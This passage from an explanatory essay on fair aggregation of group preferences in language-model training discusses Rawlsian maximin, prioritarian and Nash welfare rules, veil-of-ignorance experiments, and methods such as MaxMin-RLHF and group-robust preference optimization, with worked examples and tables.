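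Suppose ten equal-sized groups use a model. One group's satisfaction is 0.30, and each of the other nine has 0.90. More training could raise the first group to 0.31 but would lower the others to 0.40. Maximin requires the change. In an economy, Rawls could say that the government should tax the winners instead, but a developer cannot transfer satisfaction from one group to another. The trade-off may be very bad, depending on what the groups want and what the model can do.

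A maximin objective also leaves out the rest of Rawls's theory. It doesn't secure anyone's liberties first, and raising the lowest score doesn't guarantee that the score is high enough. Calling the objective "Rawlsian" therefore does little to justify it, and a developer who wants to give absolute priority to the least satisfied group needs a separate argument.

### Leximin and prioritarianism

Maximin ranks options only by how well the worst-off do, even when others could be helped without harming the worst-off. Leximin fixes this. As Shenoy and Martin explain in a discussion of Rawls, it compares the worst-off under each option, then the second worst-off if the first comparison is a tie, and so on up to the best-off. Suppose three groups have values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 under one model and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 under another. Maximin ranks the two models equally, while leximin ranks the second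 higher because its second-lowest value is higher.

Rawls favored leximin where ties matter, but leximin does not resolve Harsanyi's objection, because the smallest gain to the worst-off still outweighs any loss to the better-off.

Prioritarianism, which came up in Sen's objection to Harsanyi, gives the worst-off extra weight but not absolute priority. It maximizes

$$W = \sum_g w_g\, f(V_g),$$

where $f$ rises more and more slowly, as the square root does. The table applies the square root to the ten groups, adding a third model that is much better for the worst-off group and slightly worse for the others.

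| Model | Worst-off group | Each other group | Average value | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.840 | 0.909 |
| After more training | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.391 | 0.625 |
| Third model | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.834 | 0.912 |

The prioritarian rule ranks the third model highest, because that model doubles the worst-off group's value for a small loss in the average. It ranks the second model, which makes a disastrous trade for a gain of 0.01, below the original. The utilitarian sum ranks the original model highest. Maximin also ranks the third model highest, but it ranks the second above the original. The drawback of the prioritarian rule's flexibility is that someone has to choose $f$, and a more sharply curved function brings the rule closer to maximin.

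### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Researchers have tested versions of the original position. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) placed small groups behind a veil of ignorance to test two predictions they drew from Rawls: that the groups would agree unanimously, and that they would choose the difference principle.

The groups discussed four ways to distribute income: maximize the lowest income (the difference principle), maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. The choice affected their pay, because the experimenters then assigned each participant to an income class at random. Almost all the groups agreed on a principle. Most chose to maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, and few chose the difference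 principle.

A later American version with 470 participants at two sites found the same preference for a floor. When participants ranked the four principles from 1 to 4, the floor principle had an average rank of 1.59. The floor principle is close to the compromise that Rawls considered the most serious rival to his own view.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant belonged to a group that harvested trees, and some members had richer fields than others. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either helping the worst-off members or working where it would produce the largest total harvest. Some participants knew their own position and others did not, and their choices affected their pay.

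Weidinger and colleagues found that participants behind the veil chose to prioritize the worst-off more often and talked about fairness more often when explaining their choices. Neither political views nor attitudes to risk accounted for the difference. The researchers then told participants how the assistant's help would affect them and asked them to reconsider. Those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice, even when it went against their self-interest.

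The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants had different options. Frohlich and colleagues offered a floor as a middle option, whereas the AI studies made participants choose between the total and the worst-off. Someone who wants a high average with a decent minimum may well choose to prioritize the worst-off when no such compromise is available. The AI results therefore show that ignorance of one's position increases support for the worst-off, but not that people want maximin when they have more options.

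Concern for others is also hard to distinguish from caution about one's own luck. *Biases in choices about fairness* explains that aversion to risk and aversion to inequality imply each other in standard economic models, and that people who have more of one tend to have more of the other. Weidinger and colleagues measured risk attitudes, which makes their result more convincing than a count of choices alone. But participants who expect a random position can assume equal chances, as Harsanyi's observer does, and the worst they can expect from a harvesting game is a smaller payment, so neither Rawls's first condition nor his third holds.

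Experiments can show whether people accept a principle when they cannot favor themselves, which is useful to a developer who must justify a model to the public. But even a perfect experiment could not prove the principle just. Rawls asked what people would have good reason to agree to, and a majority can choose badly. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers called for studies of other AI applications and for studies in more regions and cultures.

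### Applying the arguments to AI models

Writers on AI alignment have mostly borrowed Rawls's procedure rather than his difference principle. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, instead of trying to identify the true ones. He considers the veil of ignorance as one of three ways to find such principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, describe alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims and want the principles to come from fair processes. Neither position settles whether a fair process would select maximin or implies that a developer should maximize the lowest reward score.

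Whether Rawls's principles apply to AI companies depends on what counts as a basic institution. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute between philosophers who include only legally coercive institutions and those who consider how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. An algorithm that helps a court decide on bail would probably qualify on either view. A private company's chatbot could qualify only on the second view, and only if people depended on it heavily.

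Rawls's first condition mostly fails when a model answers millions of separate questions. A developer can estimate how many users belong to each group and what they ask, so there is little reason to ignore probabilities. The stakes of a single answer are also usually low. A user who finds one reply too long may prefer the next, and small gains and losses can cancel out over hundreds of questions. Harsanyi's case for the average is stronger for questions like these.

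Losses do not cancel out when they keep falling on the same people. If a model misunderstands a dialect, people who speak it get worse answers whatever they ask. A single answer can also have serious consequences, as with advice about chest pain or an eviction notice. Rawls's third condition is persuasive in such cases, because better average results for others are a poor justification for a mistake that damages someone's health or makes them lose their home.

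These cases support a guaranteed minimum more clearly than they support maximin. A developer could maximize average group value while requiring every $V_g$ to stay above a floor, much as most of the laboratory groups chose to do with income. Setting the floor is the hard part. An income floor can be based on the cost of food and rent, but a reward score of 0.4 has no such meaning until someone checks how well answers with that score serve the people who receive them.

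## How models are trained for their worst-off group

Under maximin, a developer only has to identify the group that is doing worst, so there is no need to set a floor. The developer must estimate how each group is doing during training and improve the model for whichever group is behind. Two methods from 2024 do this differently. MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model for each group and applies reinforcement learning to the lowest-scoring group's reward. Group-robust preference optimization extends DPO, so it has no separate reward models and compares groups by their training loss.

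### MaxMin-RLHF

Having proved that a single pooled reward must misfit distinctive groups, Chakraborty and colleagues designed a method that works even when nobody has labeled the groups. It needs a record of which annotator made each comparison, and the developer must pick the number of groups in advance. Expectation-maximization, a standard technique for data from a mixture of unknown sources, then alternates between two steps:

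- Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model best explains that annotator's choices.
- Refit each group's reward model to the comparisons from the annotators now assigned to it.

The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts all their recorded choices, scoring each model by the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities it gives those choices. Suppose an annotator made three choices. One reward model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.34 and 0.11, so the annotator joins the first model's group, even though the second model predicted one of the choices better. Each annotator belongs entirely to one group at a time. The algorithm alternates between assigning annotators and updating the reward models until both settle.

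Once each group has a reward model, the language model's objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_g V_g(\pi)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's value under the current model and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the model to raise that group's reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. The KL penalty still applies, but the other groups' rewards don't affect the update.

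Suppose two groups start with values of 0.30 and 0.50. The early rounds all train on the first group's reward. If the groups want different things, the second group's value falls while the first group's rises, until they meet at perhaps 0.42. From then on the algorithm alternates between the two groups' rewards, because any update that helps one group leaves the other with the lower value.

This procedure relies on the groups' reward scores sharing a zero point, which comparisons cannot establish. Adding 1 to all of one group's scores could stop the algorithm from ever treating that group as the worst off.

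### Tests with simulated annotators

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the film-review data described earlier, in which 80% of the preferences favored positive sentiment and 20% favored brevity. Pooled training had ignored brevity, but MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

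The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the annotators by giving it one of six instructions, which formed three opposed pairs:

- In P1, group A wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- In P2, group A wanted concise answers, and group B wanted very informative ones with all the background.
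- In P3, group A wanted friendly, funny answers, and group B wanted unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Expectation-maximization assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The researchers then trained a language model with MaxMin-RLHF and compared it with models trained on a single pooled reward. GPT-4 also judged each model's answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates in percent. The ratios are of group A users to group B users in the pooled data.

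| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

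At a 10:1 ratio, pooled training left the minority in every pair with a win rate below 50%, meaning the judge, acting on the minority's behalf, preferred the original model more often than the trained one. MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher for these groups.

That comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF because its reward models were trained on evenly split users, while the pooled model was trained on data with few minority users. The 1:1 row is the fair baseline, and MaxMin-RLHF beat it by 1.9 and 2.9 points on P3, 0.8 and 2.0 on P2, and 1.5 and 8.0 on P1. With only 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these gains could easily be noise. All six differences favor MaxMin-RLHF, which is mild evidence of a real benefit. A more demanding test would run expectation-maximization on the 10:1 data, where only five or six of the 60 training users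 would belong to the minority.

The experiment also changes two things at once, because MaxMin-RLHF both keeps a separate reward model for each group and maximizes the lowest group's value. A developer could keep the separate reward models and maximize their sum instead, but the study did not test this. Its results therefore support learning the groups' preferences separately more than they support using maximin instead of the utilitarian sum.

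The win rates above 50% for both halves of P3 are odd, because one answer can hardly be both friendly and unfriendly. Training probably improved the answers in ways that GPT-4 rewarded under either instruction. A win rate against the original model measures only improvement over that model, so a group with a high win rate can still be poorly served.

### Worst-group training before language models

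The other method descends from group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, developed for models that are accurate on average but fail on particular kinds of data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of birds in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A normally trained network averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on its worst group, because it had partly learned to recognize the background instead of the bird.

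Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss of the group with the highest average loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta).$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$'s examples. Training requires a group label on every example, but the finished network processes every image the same way, without using the labels.

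Sagawa and colleagues found that the new objective often made little difference on its own. Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, so every group's training loss approaches zero and there is almost nothing left for the objective to reduce. The network can still fail on new examples from a small group. Stopping training early left some errors on the training examples, and the objective then affected which groups those errors fell on. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for the worst group in the birds task and two others.

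| Task | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair color in celebrity photos | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When training was stopped early, group DRO lowered average accuracy by less than 3 points on each task. Accuracy drops more between training and test data for small groups than for large ones. In one bird model, it dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To protect small groups further, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cautions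 that a low training loss for minority groups does not guarantee high test accuracy, and adds that the method needs group labels on the validation data as well.

On these tasks, a perfect network would make no errors in any group, since a waterbird in front of a forest is still a waterbird. Preference training differs because groups of people can want opposite answers, in which case no single model is perfect for all of them.

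### Group-robust preference optimization

Ramesh and colleagues applied the worst-group objective to DPO. Each comparison comes with a known group label, which they add to the prompt. Group $g$'s loss, $L_g(\pi)$, is the ordinary DPO loss averaged over that group's comparisons, and training minimizes $\max_g L_g(\pi)$. The paper abbreviates the method as GRPO, which now usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of sampled answers to one prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies the reinforcement learning algorithm for users whose rewards are distributed differently.

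A maximum over groups is awkward to optimize directly, because it jumps whenever a different group becomes the worst. The method replaces it with weights $\alpha_g$ that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

The two forms are equivalent because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number. The second form describes a game in which one player chooses the weights to make the loss high and the other adjusts the language model to make it low. The algorithm updates the weights and the model in small steps, so the weights shift gradually toward groups that keep having high losses. MaxMin-RLHF instead gives all the weight to one group in each round.

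Each update draws one comparison at random, which means that large groups come up more often. If the comparison belongs to group $g$ and has loss $\ell$, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by

$$\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons, and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. The algorithm then takes an ordinary training step on the comparison, scaled by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

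Suppose a large group supplied 80% of the comparisons and a small group 20%. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$.

The first comparison comes from the large group. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of 67%, so the loss is $-\log 0.67 = 0.40$. The factor $N/N_g$ is 1.25, and the large group's weight is multiplied by $\exp(0.1\times1.25\times0.40) = 1.051$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.513 for the large group and 0.487 for the small one. The scale of the training step is $0.513\times1.25 = 0.64$.

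The second comparison comes from the small group, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 30%. The loss is 1.20 and $N/N_g$ is 5, so the small group's weight is multiplied by $\exp(0.1\times5\times1.20) = 1.82$. After rescaling, the small group's weight is 0.634 and the large group's is 0.366. The training step's scale is now $0.634\times5 = 3.17$, about five times as large as in the first update.

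The small group's weight rose because of its factor of 5 and its higher loss. The factor makes up for how rarely the group's comparisons come up, so over many updates it cancels the effect of group size, and only the difference in loss still matters. If both groups had the same average loss, their weights would fluctuate without favoring either one.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that, on average over the random draws, the worst-group loss after $T$ updates exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

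$$2\sqrt{10\,\frac{N}{N_{\min}}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2\ln K}{T}}.$$

There are $K$ groups, the smallest group has $N_{\min}$ comparisons, and the $B$ terms are upper limits on the sizes of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, $T$, so halving it takes four times as many updates. Reaching the same bound also takes four times as many updates if the smallest group's share of the data falls from 20% to 5%. Drawing every group equally often would replace $N/N_{\min}$ with $K$ and remove this dependence on group size, but the researchers preferred the version above because it was more numerically stable.

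The proof requires a convex loss, which has no local minimum worse than the global one. It covers a model in which training changes only the last layer and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all updates, not to the final parameters. Training a whole language model does not satisfy these conditions. The bound is on training loss, so Sagawa and colleagues' warning about new examples still applies.

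### Results on artificial data and on five countries

A developer can give small groups more weight without setting up a game, by dividing each comparison's loss by its group's size. Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with this correction on artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, the two methods performed similarly, and in one version their results were identical. The adaptive weights helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn because the rewards for its answers were closer together. They acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

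The test on real data used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. The researchers used data from Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712), split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The prompt named the country and asked for the best response to the question, and the model had to answer with an option's letter. The country's most popular option was the preferred answer, and a random other option was the rejected one.

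For this test they replaced the DPO loss with the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, a variant meant to reduce overfitting. IPO takes the difference of log-ratios that DPO passes through the S-shaped curve and penalizes its squared distance from a target, $1/(2\beta)$. With their setting of $\beta = 0.01$ the target is 50, so every comparison starts with a loss of $50^2 = 2{,}500$. These large losses explain why the step size for the weights is only $5\times10^{-7}$. At the start of training, a comparison from China raises China's weight by about 1% before rescaling, and one from Japan raises Japan's by about 0.4%.

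Over five training runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst-performing country than ordinary IPO, and the five countries' losses were closer together. The weights rose for two countries on which the model had been least accurate before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that these countries' answers were inherently harder for the original model.

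The result shows that the method can redirect training toward groups whose opinions a model predicts poorly. But the test sets were small, with about 31 examples for China, so one answer changes that country's accuracy by about 3 points. The task was also to predict what most people in a named country think, which is different from giving people in that country answers they find useful. And because the most popular option always counted as the preferred answer, the experiment treated a country split 51 to 49 the same as a nearly unanimous one. It therefore could not show how the method treats groups whose members disagree.

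### A model that knows the user's group

MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust preference optimization both aim to help the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF trains a single compromise model, while group-robust preference optimization puts the group in the prompt, so its model can respond differently to each group.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the maximin solution is the same model that ordinary training would produce if the model is flexible enough to choose any probabilities for each combination of prompt and group. In that case, its best response to one group places no limit on its response to another. Optimizing for each group separately therefore maximizes every group's value, net of the KL penalty, including the lowest.

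In this ideal case, there is no conflict between groups for the worst-group objective to resolve. The objective matters in practice because the groups share the model's parameters, and it allocates the model's limited capacity to learn among them. In the debate between Rawls and Harsanyi, maximin instead allocates the benefits of a decision that binds everyone.

A developer can therefore learn little about one kind of model from results for the other. The Gemma test is no evidence that a single chatbot can find a good compromise between Nigeria and Japan, because the test never required one. A developer who cannot or should not ask users for their group would have to remove the group from the prompt. Training with the same loss would then produce a compromise model, but it would balance the model's errors in predicting each group's choices rather than each group's satisfaction.

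### Equal loss and equal satisfaction

The methods also differ in how they compare groups. MaxMin-RLHF compares them by the average reward they get from the model's own answers, which is an estimate of their satisfaction. Group-robust preference optimization compares them by the model's error in predicting their recorded choices, which can be high even for a group that the model serves well.

Suppose two groups have each compared the same two answers many times. In the united group, 95% choose the same answer. In the divided group, 60% choose one answer and 40% the other. A model that predicts a 60–40 split for both groups is exactly right for the divided group and badly wrong for the united one.

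| Group | Actual split | Predicted split | Loss | Lowest possible loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 95–5 | 60–40 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Divided | 60–40 | 60–40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The divided group has the higher loss, so the algorithm keeps raising its weight, even though no change to the model could improve the prediction for that group. The united group's loss doesn't affect the worst-group objective as long as it stays below 0.67. A model could therefore predict a 52–48 split for the united group, barely better than a coin flip, and still be optimal under this objective.

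The divided group may also be content. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.41, compared with 2.94 for a 95–5 split. If most members barely care which answer they get, either one will satisfy them. But if the split comes from two factions with strong and opposite preferences, the group does have a problem, and giving its comparisons more weight cannot solve it.

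Agarwal and Zhang identified this weakness of worst-group training in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). Their example compares two models on two data sources, one noise-free and one very noisy. Minimizing the worst loss selects a model whose loss on one source exceeds the lowest achievable loss by 0.21. The other model never exceeds it by more than 0.03 on either source. They proposed instead minimizing the largest gap between any group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. In the table above, this rule would direct training to the united group.

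*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same correction to groups of patients for whom different medical tests are available. Even if two groups come from the same population, a model can usually predict better for the one with more tests, so comparing their raw losses is unfair. For every group, an excess loss of zero means that the model cannot do better. Calculating excess loss requires each group's lowest possible loss, which nobody knows in advance. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) estimates it by running a separate optimization for each group alongside the main one. With language models, that could mean training an extra model per group, which would give up much of DPO's simplicity.

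Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which the ordinary worst-loss rule arguably balances the groups better, so excess loss is not always preferable. For preference training, though, I see little reason to let a group's internal disagreement determine its priority.

Subtracting the minimum still doesn't make loss a measure of satisfaction, because a model can predict perfectly which of two bad answers a group will choose and have nothing better to offer. Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on artificial data, where the true rewards are known. In one setting, with groups of equal size but unequal difficulty, worst-group IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO, but the answers it ranked highest fell further short of the best available reward in the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The DPO version of the method improved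 both loss and reward in the same setting. Since a lower worst-group loss only sometimes means better answers, developers have to check the answers too.

### Later methods

MaxMin-RLHF has become a common point of comparison, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls it the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that it and several alternatives make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice. Its main practical drawback is the amount of computation it requires. *MPO* (2025) points out that a developer has to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning on competing objectives, which can also make training unstable.

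Work on the worst-group loss has tried to make the weights less erratic. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tracks each group's difficulty over time, concentrates the extra weight on a few persistently difficult groups, and caps how much any group can receive. The paper develops the method for supervised training and suggests extending it to preference data, where groups usually have even fewer examples and reweighting all of them would amplify noise. A cap would also limit the damage in the example above, although the divided group would still look difficult. *TPO* (2026) builds robustness into DPO at three levels, aiming to make models more reliable across diverse users and settings.

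*Projection Optimization* (2025) considers a person who wants a model with no obvious drawback, meaning that every reward, net of the KL penalty, exceeds some floor. The maximin value is the highest floor that any model can meet. The paper also derives MaxMin-RLHF's objective as the limit of a power mean as $p$ goes to minus infinity, so maximin is one end of a range of rules that a developer can choose from.

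## Nash welfare and adjustable rules between sum and maximin

Nash welfare lies between the utilitarian sum and maximin. It gives a badly served group more influence than the sum does, but a large enough gain for others can still outweigh that group's loss. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who asked in 1950 how two people should split the gains from a deal when either can refuse it.

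### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash described a bargain by the pairs of utilities that two people could reach together, including by tossing a coin between agreements, and by a disagreement point $(d_1, d_2)$, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. The solution divides their joint gains in a way that is both fair and Pareto-efficient, as *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on preference training, summarizes it. Nash set four conditions:

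- Efficiency: no other agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or the unit of either person's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: taking away agreements other than the chosen one does not change the choice.

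Only maximizing the product of the gains, $(V_1-d_1)(V_2-d_2)$, meets all four conditions. Scale invariance lets us measure each person's gain in units that put the agreement with the highest product at $(1,1)$. The gains from any other agreement then add up to at most 2, because mixing $(1,1)$ with a small chance of an agreement whose gains total more than 2 would raise the product. If every split totaling 2 or less were possible, the two positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would select $(1,1)$. Removing the extra splits doesn't change this choice, so $(1,1)$ also solves the original problem.

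Groups of chatbot users don't negotiate, so a developer has to choose the disagreement point, the outcome from which each group's gains are measured. The reference model is a natural candidate because it is what everyone gets without preference training. In the running example, answer X gives the large and small groups 0.90 and 0.10, Y gives them 0.70 and 0.45, and Z gives both 0.55. If the reference model is worth 0 to both groups, Y has the highest weighted product of gains. If it is worth 0.50 to both, Z wins because only Z leaves both groups better off. If it is worth 0.60 to the large group and 0.05 to the small one, X wins, with a weighted product of 0.21 against 0.13 for Y.

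A group that the reference model already serves well therefore keeps its advantage. This may be reasonable in a wage negotiation, where a worker with another job offer has leverage. It is harder to defend when a group has the advantage only because it wrote more of the text on the internet.

Most work on AI models avoids this issue by setting the disagreement point to zero and maximizing the plain product of values, but that product depends on where each group's scale starts. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* notes that subtracting each person's minimum reward first, as in Nash's bargaining rule, removes this dependence.

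### An argument for the plain product

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argued for the plain product without any bargaining. They considered a system that takes a series of actions affecting several agents, each with their own reward function. A fairness measure gives every policy a score, and they proposed four axioms for it:

- Pareto optimality: a policy that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone gets a higher score.
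- Anonymity: swapping the agents' labels does not change the score.
- Continuity: if a policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as it does.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each agent's values under them.

If at least four actions are available in every state, any measure that meets these axioms must rank policies by the product of the agents' values. Maximin fails the first axiom because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst-off. It also fails the last axiom, as does generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum that gives lower values larger weights.

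The last axiom largely determines how the rule weighs one agent's gain against another's loss. Suppose two agents have values of 2 and 1 under policy A, and 1 and 2 under policy B. The policies are equally good by anonymity. Moving from B to A doubles the first agent's value and halves the second's, so the last axiom implies that doubling one agent's value exactly offsets halving another's, whatever their starting levels.

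The axiom is not obviously right. If a medical chatbot's value rises from 0.01 to 0.02 for one group and falls from 0.80 to 0.40 for another, Nash welfare with equal weights stays the same. Many people would say that the first group gained almost nothing and the second lost a great deal. Someone who thinks the change makes things worse overall has to reject the axiom, and then Mandal and Gan's theorem no longer singles out Nash welfare.

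The axiom is more attractive when nobody knows how to compare the groups' reward scales. Multiplying all of one group's values by 3 leaves every ratio unchanged, so it cannot change which policy has the highest product, though it can change which has the highest sum. Suppose policy A gives two groups 0.6 and 0.2, and policy B gives them 0.4 and 0.3. A has the higher sum, but tripling the second group's values gives B the higher sum. This is probably the best reason for a developer whose reward models have arbitrary units to use Nash welfare.

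Anonymity requires a welfare function to treat every agent alike, so its ranking of policies can depend on whether an agent is a person or a group. If 80 people each get value $V_1$ from a policy and another 20 each get $V_2$, the product over all 100 people is $V_1^{80}V_2^{20}$, which ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare over the two groups does with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Treating each group as one agent would give the two groups equal weight.

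Mandal and Gan also compared Nash welfare with maximin. With $n$ agents, the policy with the highest product gives each of them at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the maximin policy, if the maximin policy gives everyone more than zero. This is the best possible guarantee, and it is reassuring for two groups but weak for ten, since one of the ten could end up with little more than a tenth of its maximin value. In the worst case, learning to maximize the product from limited experience also becomes exponentially harder as agents are added.

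Some evidence from language models suggests that a product can work better than a sum as a training reward. In *GTAlign* (2025), a weighted product raised a measure of social welfare by 7.2% on average across tasks and outperformed the weighted sum. But the two parties were the user and the language model, so the result is only weak evidence of how a product would work for groups of users who disagree.

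### One family with an adjustable exponent

A developer who finds the sum too harsh on minorities and Nash welfare too fixed on ratios can choose a rule between them. The power mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p(V) = \Big(\sum_g w_g V_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

for positive group values and weights that add up to 1. It has three landmark cases:

- At $p=1$ it is the weighted sum.
- As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes $\prod_g V_g^{\,w_g}$, which is Nash welfare.
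- As $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes $\min_g V_g$, which is maximin. The weights stop mattering because the smallest value swamps the others.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) notes that the power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a standard set of axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. Independence of scale here means that multiplying everyone's values by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Mandal and Gan's axiom is stricter because it allows a different multiplier for each agent, and Nash welfare is the only power mean that satisfies it. The other power means need units that are comparable between groups. All of them except the sum and the minimum also need a meaningful zero, according to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024).

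The next table applies the formula to the running example.

| Exponent $p$ | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 | X |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | X |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Y |
| −2 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.55 | Y |
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.55 | Z |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Z |

X and Y tie where $0.8(0.9^p) + 0.2(0.1^p) = 0.8(0.7^p) + 0.2(0.45^p)$, which happens at $p \approx 0.31$. Y and Z tie at $p \approx -7.3$. X ranks first for exponents above 0.31, Y for those between −7.3 and 0.31, and Z for those below −7.3. A developer unsure whether to use $p=0$ or $p=-5$ would get Y either way, but choosing 0.4 instead of 0.2 would change the result from Y to X.

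The exponent also has a direct meaning during training. Differentiating the power mean shows how much a small increase in one group's value is worth:

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial V_g} = M_p^{\,1-p}\; w_g\, V_g^{\,p-1}.$$

The factor $M_p^{1-p}$ is the same for every group, so each group's influence on the next update is proportional to $w_g V_g^{p-1}$. This is the group's weight under the sum ($p=1$) and its weight divided by its current value under Nash welfare ($p=0$). If the model currently gives answer Y, with values of 0.70 for the large group and 0.45 for the small group, the small group has 20% of the influence at $p=1$, 28% at $p=0$, 48% at $p=-2$ and 97% at $p=-10$. If the model gives X, the small group has 69% at $p=0$ because its value is only 0.10.

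A developer can estimate the group values, calculate these weights, train briefly on the weighted sum of group rewards, and repeat. *Projection Optimization* similarly solves a series of problems that each maximize a weighted sum. These move the model toward a target region containing every list of values whose power mean reaches a chosen level. Both procedures apply the power mean to average values. Applying it to the rewards of each answer and then averaging is a different objective, and Kim and colleagues analyze both versions.

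### Alpha-fairness and the exponential family

Network engineers use the same family under another name. They had to share limited capacity among users, and found that maximizing total traffic could leave some users with very poor service. Their solution, alpha-fairness, maximizes $\sum_g w_g U_\alpha(V_g)$, where

$$U_\alpha(v) = \frac{v^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \;\;(\alpha \neq 1), \qquad U_1(v) = \log v.$$

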